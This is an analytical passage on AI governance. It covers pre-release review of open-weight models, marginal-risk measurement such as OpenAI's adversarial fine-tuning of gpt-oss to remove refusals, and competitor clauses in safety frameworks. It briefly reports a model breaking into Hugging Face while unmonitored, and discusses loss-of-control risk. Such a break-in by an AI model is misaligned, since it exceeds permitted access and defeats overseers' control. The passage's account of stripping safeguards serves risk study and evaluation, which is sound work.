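Because public weights cannot be recalled, a policy should not rely on recalling them. But this is a poor reason to skip review before release, when the developer still controls the weights. On the figures in the table, delaying a release for testing raises its value from 2 to 6.4 if the weights will be public, but lowers it from 8.4 to 6.4 if the developer can withdraw the model in time. A framework that reviews closed models but exempts open ones therefore gets the priorities backwards. Closed models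 may well deserve review too, because they can do serious damage before anyone withdraws them, but irreversibility strengthens the case for reviewing open ones. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the European Union's voluntary code of practice follows this reasoning. The code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release because they can't easily monitor open weights afterwards.

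One better argument for the exemption is that users can strip an open model's safeguards within minutes, so reviewing those safeguards would be pointless. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, for instance by fine-tuning them. That is true, but a closed model's developer can watch for this and cut off the user. A more convincing reply is that a review can test the model with its safeguards removed. MacCarthy describes such a test, in which Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a stripped Chinese model how to make poliovirus and got an answer. MacCarthy doesn't say whether the instructions would have worked, which a government reviewer would need to find out.

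The other argument is that if American developers submit to a review and Chinese ones don't, the same dangerous capability may reach the public anyway, and Chinese companies may gain the customers. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3, because it relies on developers' cooperation. This argument from inevitability is sound when comparable Chinese weights are already public or will be within the 30 days, but it fails for an American open model that is clearly ahead of Chinese models.

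The reported plan to review open models at the frontier would exempt many weaker models for which a review could achieve little. But "frontier" may be the wrong threshold if it means the level of the best closed models. An open model could fall short of that level and still be much more dangerous than anything people can already download. Its release would then be the irreversible step that most needed a review.

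## The release of gpt-oss and the measurement of marginal risk

To find out whether a new open model is more dangerous than anything people can already download, evaluators have to measure the difference. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed six steps for doing so. Its 25 co-authors were mostly academics, but some worked at Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which publish or host open models. Its steps cover only deliberate misuse, and measure marginal risk against closed models or older technology such as web search. A year later, the UK-led *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that the risks of openness should be judged by their marginal risk.

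Kapoor and colleagues tried out the steps on two kinds of misuse:

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to state-backed groups | Individuals and online groups targeting acquaintances or public figures |
| 2. Existing risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
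| 3. Existing defences | Layered security, and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms take down known images |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of success with an open model | Vast numbers of images, and several cases of clear harm |
| 5. Ease of defending against the new risk | Defenders can use the same models | The models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can stop them spreading |
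| 6. Uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

They judged the marginal risk low in the first case and "considerable" in the second. So "marginal" here means additional, and an additional risk can be large. People who hear that a release carries "marginal risk" may take the word in its everyday sense and think somebody has shown the risk to be small.

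If Saxe is right that GLM-5.2 reached attackers before most defenders could use Claude Mythos Preview, the assumption about defenders' access no longer holds, and no one should reuse the low 2024 rating for finding software flaws without redoing the analysis.

Kapoor and colleagues also used the six steps to grade seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. For example, researchers had shown that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but the same information was on the internet, so this finding alone didn't show that the models added risk. Two other studies had found that language models gave people no significant advantage over internet access alone in getting the information needed for a biological attack.

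Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study may still be right, but that these studies don't demonstrate an increased risk by themselves. They don't demonstrate a low risk either. A developer who wants to publish weights can't treat the lack of good evidence as a favourable result, especially since waiting is most valuable when a test could still reveal a danger.

Kapoor and colleagues also allow comparison with a hypothetical alternative, such as offering the same model only through the developer's servers, instead of with the world as it is. The two baselines can give quite different results, because a model may add little to what people can already download and still be much easier to misuse than it would have been behind a monitored service. A good estimate of marginal risk also doesn't settle whether to release the model, because the six steps leave out the benefits of releasing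 it, the drawbacks of withholding it, and dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

### How OpenAI estimated the worst case

OpenAI made a comparison of this kind before it released the weights of gpt-oss, a language model in two sizes, in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) noted in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of open models had been reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests, even though a determined attacker can train the refusals away.

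So the researchers simulated an attacker by training the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests, and then to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who couldn't build an equally good model from scratch. OpenAI didn't release the resulting models.

On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused to answer. After the adversarial fine-tuning, the model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. An evaluation that counted only refusals would have given the released version a perfect result and missed what it could do after fine-tuning.

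The researchers compared the trained model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They used the comparison with o3 mainly to assess absolute risk. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, a threshold in its safety framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. If gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it was presumably below High too. They used the comparison with the open models to assess marginal risk, meaning the risk gpt-oss would add to that from models anyone could already download.

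| Test | Trained gpt-oss against o3 | Trained gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 1 point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long questions about biological threats | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| Troubleshooting experts' own protocols | Lower | Significantly higher |
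| Four outside biology tests, on average | Similar | About 3 to 5 points above R1 with web browsing |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

Cybersecurity training raised scores on the professional challenges slightly, but by less than the margin of error. Most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer, but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden inside a live system.

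The study's only cybersecurity baseline was o3, so it doesn't measure how much hacking ability gpt-oss added beyond that of existing open models. If every model scored zero on the simulated networks, that test couldn't have shown a difference anyway. The test is still good evidence about absolute risk, because a model that can't complete an easy exercise is unlikely to carry out a serious attack alone.

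The study concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but didn't significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the adversarially trained model did not reach High capability in either field. OpenAI then published the weights.

### Which way the comparison is biased

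OpenAI gave its own model the adverse training but tested the open rivals without it. This makes the rivals look weaker than they would be if an attacker trained them, and so overstates how much gpt-oss added. To use invented figures, suppose the training raises gpt-oss from 60 points to 70, while a rival scores 62 without it and would score 69 with it. The study would report a lead of 8 points, but an attacker who trained both models would find a difference of only 1. Because the bias runs against OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss added little, it makes that conclusion more convincing.

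But the bias may not be very large. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web browsing. The researchers used other means to get around the rival models' refusals on the long questions about biological threats. They also tested a Perplexity product that was reportedly built on DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The lead of 3 to 5 points comes from a comparison that already accounts for browsing, so equal treatment might not have removed all of it.

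Other limitations could have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training datasets and simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might have got better results from the model. They also compared models only by their test scores. An attacker might prefer a model with the same score if it was easier to train, cheaper to run or less prone to making things up. In that case, releasing it would add risk that the test scores didn't measure.

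### One release on one date

The study is good evidence that, in August 2025, the release of gpt-oss added little biological capability beyond what people could already get from a few named open models. Broader claims need further evidence.

A low marginal risk doesn't show that the absolute risk was acceptable. If the existing open models had already been extremely dangerous, an equally dangerous gpt-oss would have passed the same comparison. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and say developers should also consider absolute risk. Their evidence on absolute risk depends largely on o3 being below the High threshold, and an outside review gives some reason to think o3 was not far below it.

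METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods of the gpt-oss study before the release. It noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations, all except the test of finding errors in laboratory protocols. METR therefore asked OpenAI for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but didn't disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. The trained gpt-oss fell short of the expert baseline of 54% on the protocol test, but outsiders can't check how close the model came to OpenAI's threshold for High.

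The study also couldn't rule out that later tools would make gpt-oss more capable. The weights will stay public while people invent better software for running models and better ways to train them. These tools could affect marginal risk if harm begins at a threshold, even though they would also improve the rival models.

Suppose a novice can carry out an attack only with a model that scores at least 70 on some test. Gpt-oss scores 64 and the best other open model scores 60 (these figures are also invented). Neither makes the attack possible, so gpt-oss adds no harm. If new tools then raise both scores by 7 points, gpt-oss reaches 71 and the other model 67. Gpt-oss still leads by 4 points, but now it alone makes the attack possible. If further improvements bring the gain to 12 points, both models pass the threshold, so the marginal risk of gpt-oss returns to zero while the absolute risk stays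 high. A small difference in scores at release can become a large difference in harm and later disappear.

METR points out that the study omitted another route to greater capability. A biology company with more resources than OpenAI's imagined attacker might retrain gpt-oss for its own research and then publish the improved weights, which could make the model more dangerous even if the company meant no harm.

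Even if one release adds little marginal risk, many such releases could add a lot. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of them could gradually reach High or worse without any single release looking like a large step.

### When the baseline moves

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel grant that OpenAI's approach "may seem sensible" but object that it uses "a moving target", depends on the company's internal frameworks and had no external oversight. The last objection is a little too strong, given METR's review. OpenAI adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, and METR considered five of the six most urgent fully implemented. But the review fell well short of independent approval. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and did not assess whether releasing the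 weights was a good idea.

The objection to a moving baseline is partly right. A baseline has to move to describe what people could otherwise use. If we compared a model released in 2026 with those available in 2024, we would blame its developer for capabilities that others had made public in between. But a moving baseline can't set a limit on acceptable danger, because it rises whenever somebody publishes a stronger model. To set that limit, a developer needs a threshold that stays fixed when rivals release stronger models.

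New open models also make measurements of marginal risk go out of date quickly, and this one began to do so before OpenAI had finished it. The non-profit SecureBio ran the four outside biology tests with OpenAI and completed its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out. The lead of 3 to 5 points is therefore over DeepSeek R1 with browsing, and gpt-oss may not have led the best open model available at its release.

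Within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open models of similar capability, as Özcan and colleagues report, but they did not present comparable evaluations. In hindsight, this gives OpenAI an inevitability argument. If people would soon have had equivalent weights anyway, withholding gpt-oss would have kept any extra capability from attackers for only a few weeks. The argument is plausible but needs evidence that the newer models were equally dangerous. Since their models came so soon afterwards, the two companies would probably have published at about the same time without OpenAI's example, but nobody has shown this.

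DeepSeek and Alibaba could have made a similar argument with gpt-oss as their baseline. Once gpt-oss was public, a model that was no more dangerous would have added little risk. That may well have been true of their models, but without published tests, "we can only take their word for it", as Özcan and colleagues put it.

### How developers evaluate open models in 2026

OpenAI's study remains unusual. In May 2026, the research institute RAND published *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a review of 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. The review argues that most existing evaluation practices suit closed models and miss the risks particular to open ones. Only one family met all four of the evaluation approaches it proposes, and most met none.

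The reviewers proposed the four approaches themselves, so developers who failed to meet them did not necessarily break any rule they had accepted. *Beyond the Binary* found that developers have no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release advanced models openly. But the result suggests that for most open models, outsiders have little basis for checking a claim that the release added no serious risk.

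Poor evaluation by one developer also makes the next developer's evaluation harder. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models because they lacked the capacity to do so for all of them. If each developer published a worst-case estimate for its own model, others could use it as a baseline. At present, a careful developer has to test its competitors' models as well as its own, or accept a biased comparison.

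In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which follows OpenAI's approach in some respects and goes further in others. They call worst-case testing under adverse training necessary before an open release. They also recommend comparing a new model with existing tools, but warn that this comparison "does not settle the question" of how much harm the release could eventually cause. Because a developer can't keep dangerous users away from public weights, they would set lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones.

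Tse and colleagues recommend basing scrutiny of an open model on how it compares with the closed frontier. Models that exceed the frontier would get the most intensive testing, including an outside audit, while those well below it would need only simplified evaluation. This saves effort on weak models, but it has the same problem as using "frontier" as a threshold for government review. The closed frontier rises over time, so a model with a given ability to break into software could need an audit one year and only a light check the next, even if no comparable weights were public. They partly guard against this by also adopting "red lines", dangerous outcomes that would suspend a release regardless of what competitors had done.

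Under the new recommendations, developers should also keep evaluating a model after release, repeating the relevant tests whenever they make a material change, such as to the training methods, the tools the model can use or the way they release it. They should also periodically review whether the general growth in capabilities calls for a different threshold. Developers make most of these changes themselves, but other people may change a public model's risk just as much. The developer can learn about that only indirectly, through modified versions on hosting sites, reports of incidents, or patterns of abuse on similar closed models.

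If a later test shows that a public model is too dangerous, Tse and colleagues say the response must come from the wider ecosystem, such as hosting platforms that restrict access to the model. The developer can also hold back its next model and warn the people who maintain defences. A bad result is much more useful during a staged release like that of GLM-5.3, when the developer can still decide not to make the weights public.

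## Safety frameworks that allow weaker safeguards when a competitor has none

The red lines that Concordia AI and Z.ai proposed would suspend a release regardless of what competitors had done. Several American companies have less strict safety frameworks, with competitor clauses that allow weaker safeguards when a rival has none. A safety framework is a published policy that sets out the safeguards a company requires at each level of capability. Competitor clauses make a standing rule of the inevitability argument that protecting one model achieves little if attackers can get the same help from an unprotected one.

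By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six of these organisations referred in their frameworks to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

### OpenAI's four conditions

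OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It deals only with severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying a model that reaches High capability in one of these areas, and during development as well if the model reaches Critical capability.

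The competitor clause applies when another company develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, on four conditions:

1. OpenAI has rigorously confirmed what the other company did.
2. It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
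4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and shares information to validate this.

If the second condition is true, the inevitability argument is sound almost by definition. But that is hard to know, and OpenAI makes the judgement itself. The fourth condition is weaker than it sounds because its only minimum is the rival's level. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of attacks and the rival's stopped 10%, OpenAI could drop to 15% and still meet the condition.

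Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When the company's Safety Advisory Group reviews whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors. The four conditions don't apply to this part of the review, so a rival's weak safeguards could influence the group without any public acknowledgement.

Critics objected to the clause when it appeared (Fortune, 2025), but it probably still stands. In August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). On September 1 it was still using the framework to rate its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*). Four weeks later it said it was still working on a framework for its new training practices (*Towards safety cases for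 frontier AI training*). OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement since.

### How the other companies' wording differs

| Company | When a competitor's conduct matters | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to 2026 | Another developer has passed a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, while acknowledging the overall risk and urging the US government to regulate |
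| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models have similar capabilities and weaker security | Lower the security it recommends for its own model |
| Meta, February 2025 | The catastrophe could happen without Meta's model | Treat its model as below the critical threshold |

Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. The 2024 version was much broader. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards because a rival was about to pass a threshold, and Anthropic did not promise to stay more protective than that rival. Anthropic justified this by arguing that the added risk attributable to it would be "small". But it also committed to push for regulation that would reduce the total risk, which OpenAI's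 clause doesn't require. Anthropic's 2026 policy has replaced this text.

Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but kept a narrower one about security. The narrower line is quite convincing when equivalent weights are already public, since a thief gains little by stealing what anyone can download. But "publicly available" could also describe a model that a rival sells through an online service and guards badly, and thieves may not have stolen that model yet. If they have a 10% chance of stealing it and a separate 10% chance of stealing a second badly guarded model with the same capabilities, their chance of getting at least one rises to 19%.

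Meta builds the comparison with other models into its threshold. A model is critical only if the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model." This is a but-for test, so it has trouble with outcomes that have more than one sufficient cause. If two models would each enable the same attack, neither is critical by this definition, because the attack could occur with the other. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. They also point out that if Meta releases a model with weak safeguards, its competitors may use that model as their baseline.

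Google DeepMind and Meta may have revised their frameworks since October 2025. Companies often change these policies, and two years earlier each of the three companies in the table had a different version or none.

### What a company would have to find out

To use a competitor clause properly, a company must show that the rival's model has passed the capability threshold, that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards, and that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase total risk. Williams and colleagues argue that all three are hard to show, and that the frameworks don't explain how companies would do it.

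Companies struggle to judge even their own models' capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold for stricter protections, so it applied them as a precaution. A company assessing a rival's model has much less information and may have to rely on press releases and test results that are incomplete, exaggerated or not comparable with its own. Uncertainty about its own model led Anthropic to add safeguards, but a company that mistakenly thinks a rival's model is dangerous may remove them.

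Safeguards are even harder to assess from outside. Developers keep some of them secret for commercial or security reasons, and different training techniques can produce equally good protection. Few companies seem to have a rigorous way to measure how well their safeguards work. They could learn more by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. Open-weight models are probably the easiest to assess, because anyone can download them and try to get past the refusals. OpenAI tried to get past gpt-oss's refusals before releasing it.

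If a company wrongly concludes that a rival has left a dangerous model unprotected and lowers its own safeguards in response, other companies could then correctly invoke their own competitor clauses, because the first company's model really is poorly protected. One mistake is enough to start this, as in the unilateralist's curse. If five companies each have an independent 10% chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one does is about 41%. Williams and colleagues warn of a similar race to the bottom, in which the least responsible company sets the standard for the industry.

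### When misuse stays the same

Suppose a company has correctly found that a rival's equally capable model has no safeguards. Misuse would stay the same after the company lowered its own safeguards only if three more things were true. Williams and colleagues consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely:

1. Bad actors know about the rival's model.
2. They can switch to it easily.
3. They gain nothing by using the two models together.

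To see how much the first two matter, suppose 100 people want help with an attack. The company's safeguards stop 90% of those who try its model, while the rival's model helps everyone who tries it. If all 100 know about the rival's model and can use it, they all get help whatever the company does, so its safeguards achieve nothing.

Now suppose 30 of the 100 use the company's model because it is better known or because they can't run the rival's. The other 70 get help from the rival's model, and 3 of the 30 get past the company's safeguards, so 73 get help. If the company removes its safeguards, all 100 get help, an increase of more than a third. (These figures are invented.) Switching to the rival's model is probably easy in most cases, but an attacker who is used to a chatbot may find it hard to set up an open model on rented computers.

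The third condition can fail even if every attacker is well informed and skilled. One model might be better at planning an attack and another at writing the code for it. An attacker with unrestricted access to both might then succeed when they would have failed with either one alone. The second company's safeguards may therefore not be redundant even if the two models have similar average scores.

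### Accidents and loss of control

A competitor clause makes little sense for accidents, such as a chatbot giving someone bad medical advice, reinforcing a delusion or helping with a suicide attempt. Unlike attackers, most people harmed in these ways don't look for the least protected model, and a rival's weak safeguards don't reduce the harm to the company's own users.

Suppose a company's rival has 10 million users and its model causes 10 serious accidents per million users, or 100 in all. The company has 100 million users, but its safeguards keep the rate to 1 per million, so its model also causes 100. If the company lowered its safeguards to the rival's level, its model would cause 1,000 accidents, and the total would rise from 200 to 1,100. The largest companies have the most to gain from saving money on safeguards, and by this reasoning they would also do the most harm by weakening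 them.

OpenAI's clause covers only severe harm in its three areas, so it doesn't permit the company to weaken protections against bad medical advice. But one of the three areas is AI that improves itself, where OpenAI worries about losing control of a system. That risk may also grow with the number of models. If one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control catastrophe, the chance that at least one model causes one is 1.99% with two independent models and about 9.6% with ten. The combined chance would be lower if the same conditions made the models fail together, and could be higher if escaped models exchanged code or reinforced each other's harmful behaviour, as Williams and colleagues suggest they might.

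### Five asbestos mines

A company that lowers its safeguards may also be legally liable for harm that keeping them would not have prevented. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. None of the mines protects the worker. If one had, exposure at the other four would still have caused the disease, so each company can truthfully say that its precautions would not have prevented it. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable. These courts set aside the but-for test when several parties contribute to a harm, because otherwise the worker could not recover damages from any of them.

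The asbestos example shows that "we added nothing" may be a poor legal defence, but it is about responsibility for past harm, so it can't show that one more company's safeguards would have helped. The risk of liability could be greatest for a company that recognises a danger, installs safeguards and later weakens them because of a competitor, since it can't easily argue that the harm was unforeseeable. OpenAI's promise to acknowledge any change publicly would help create a record that it had recognised the danger. Williams and colleagues don't offer a full legal analysis, and courts may treat AI misuse differently from asbestos.

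### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) describes two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers did not consistently specify which one they used.

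OpenAI's framework uses two different baselines. Its High threshold for biology compares the help a model gives novices with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", so a competitor's new model can't change that threshold. But the competitor clause, which helps decide which safeguards OpenAI needs, uses a baseline that includes AI models already released by competitors. A model can therefore meet the High threshold and still get weaker safeguards because of a competitor's recent release.

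A post-AI baseline allows risk to build up gradually, as Wallace and colleagues warned in their study of gpt-oss. Suppose society decides at the start that AI models may raise annual risk by at most 5 units above the pre-AI level, and developers agree that a new model is tolerable if it adds no more than 1 unit to the risk from models already available. Ten successive releases that each add 0.9 units would all meet the developers' standard, but together they would add 9 units, which exceeds society's limit.

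| Release | Added since the previous release | Total above the pre-AI level | Passes the 1-unit test? | Within the 5-unit limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.9 | 4.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 0.9 | 5.4 | Yes | No |
| 10 | 0.9 | 9.0 | Yes | No |

All ten developers pass the test, but the total goes over the limit at the sixth release and ends at almost twice the limit. A higher limit would only delay this, because if each release adds at least e units, the total will exceed any limit L after L/e further releases. Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog that doesn't notice the water slowly heating up.

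A commenter on the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* worked out a more extreme case. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligence, and the first one built has only a 10% chance of being safe. With one developer, the chance of catastrophe is 72%. A second raises it to 86.4%, and a third to 89.28%. Each developer, taking the other two as given, could correctly report that it adds less than three percentage points to the risk, even though catastrophe is very likely.

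### Fixed baselines and caps

If the developers in the table had compared each model with the pre-AI world, the sixth developer's model would have been 0.4 units over the limit and would have needed better safeguards before release. The developer could not have justified weaker safeguards by pointing to the fifth model, because the pre-AI baseline does not include it.

Comparing each model with the pre-AI world works well if attackers always use the most capable model, so that the newest one determines the total risk. It works less well when risks add up across models. Suppose the limit is 5 units of harm, and three companies release chatbots that each cause accidents worth 4 units. Each chatbot is within the limit, but together they cause 12 units of harm. To prevent that, somebody has to cap the total. Once the total reached 5, a company could add risk only if another reduced its own.

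A cap has problems too. The sixth developer adds no more risk than each of the first five did, so making it alone pay for extra safeguards may seem unfair. A regulator could instead require all six to improve their safeguards, although it couldn't do this for models whose weights are already public. No single company can enforce a cap on its competitors or see all the information needed to set one. Alaga and Chen more modestly recommend that developers state which baseline they use, be more open about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

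### The case for competitor clauses

A fixed baseline can require safeguards that achieve nothing. If a rival publishes the weights of a model that helps hackers, and every hacker can use it, a second company can't lower the risk of hacking by refusing the same requests. Its refusals will still inconvenience security researchers, and it will spend money it could have used more effectively. Williams and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably ask why it should pay for safeguards that don't make the world appreciably safer. The company may also lose customers to a rival that doesn't pay for them, although a reputation for safety can attract customers.

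Safeguards can take substantial resources. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring of models in training and testing uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference (the running of the models) that it monitors. But the argument for weakening safeguards when a competitor has none does not work for this monitoring, which is meant to catch a company's own model doing something dangerous. The monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. The break-in would have been just as harmful if a competitor had also failed to monitor its models. The case for a competitor clause is therefore much better for refusals and access limits, which attackers can avoid by switching models,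 than for measures that contain a company's own systems.

Defenders can also argue that comparisons are often the only measurements available. Catastrophes are rare, so there is little data for estimating their absolute probability. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in more ordinary uses of AI. Organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system often can't find out how many errors either one makes, because the true outcomes emerge late, cost too much to check or never become known. The paper recommends comparing the two instead. European transport regulators have a similar principle, that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

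Releasing a model as dangerous as a competitor's may increase the total harm, because the competitor's model remains available. The total risk would not rise if the new model replaced the old one and was no more dangerous. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

A company that finds absolute risk hard to measure can compare its model with either a competitor's model or the tools people had before AI, so the difficulty isn't a reason to choose the competitor's model as the baseline. For the pre-AI comparison, researchers can give one group of novices the new model and another group the tools available in 2021, and see which group does better on a laboratory task. That is expensive, but the company controls both sides of the experiment. To compare its safeguards with a closed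 rival's, it needs information that the rival may not want to share.

Established risk management gives another reason to set the limit early. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a process in which an organisation decides at the planning stage how much risk is acceptable, before it analyses or evaluates the risk. The paper finds that new AI safety practices often don't fit this process. A company that keeps to a limit set in advance can still use a post-AI baseline to work out which safeguards would help. If a rival's model has already pushed the total risk over the limit, the comparison may show that extra refusals are useless and that the company should spend the money on defences or on persuading governments to act, but it doesn't make the total acceptable.

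### Baselines in California and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, and the European Union's code of practice both expect the largest developers to document how they manage severe risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's document for both. In it, OpenAI says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough, and it makes no exception for what rivals have done. The framework also keeps the 2021 baseline for biological and chemical weapons.

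The risks in this document include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. "Materially contribute" is much easier to meet than Meta's "uniquely enabling", because two models can both contribute to an attack that either would have made possible. The threshold for harm is also far lower than the thousands of casualties in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says it will continue to use both documents, so if it invoked the competitor clause in one, it would presumably still have to keep the promises in the other. This is good evidence of how OpenAI understands its obligations, but it doesn't prove that either set of rules forbids a competitor clause.

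The European rules seem to treat security and safety differently. Williams and colleagues think the code's security commitment appears to let a company compare its model with open ones when deciding how well to protect it from theft. They find it less clear whether a company may make the same comparison for safety measures such as refusals and monitoring, and think the underlying AI Act is also ambiguous. There is good reason to separate the two, because a thief gains almost nothing by stealing a model if an equivalent is free to download, while safety measures also protect a company's own users from accidents, and those users need that protection whatever its competitors publish.

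## Whether one company achieves anything by stopping alone

A unilateral pause happens when a company stops building a model it can't make safe enough, even though its rivals haven't promised to do the same. For more than two years, Anthropic gave the impression that it would pause alone if necessary. It described its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause.

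Anthropic defends the change by arguing that pausing alone could make the world less safe, which goes further than the usual inevitability argument that it would achieve nothing. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026), the company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies "would set the pace" and the careful ones could no longer carry out research on safety. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

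If one company stopped, others would very plausibly continue. The fastest of them would set the pace, and it may or may not be the least careful. The effect on safety research depends on how long the pause lasts. A paused company can still study its existing models and sell access to them. After three months its researchers would probably have plenty left to do, but after three years they might be studying obsolete systems with much less money.

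Anthropic also acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen", though it thinks the situation likely enough to prepare for. No rival had yet forced the company to choose between pausing and falling behind. The change therefore rests on a forecast of what rivals would do, and Anthropic's own conduct may affect whether it comes true.

Anthropic (2026), in its announcement of version 3.0, gave further reasons why the old promise had become hard to keep. The company's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and by the time they finished there were more powerful models to test. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company, since RAND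 had reported that security against the most capable attackers was "currently not possible". A promise to wait for such safeguards could mean a pause of several years.

### When Anthropic still promises to wait

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix adds commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
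|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed to do so |
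| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress.

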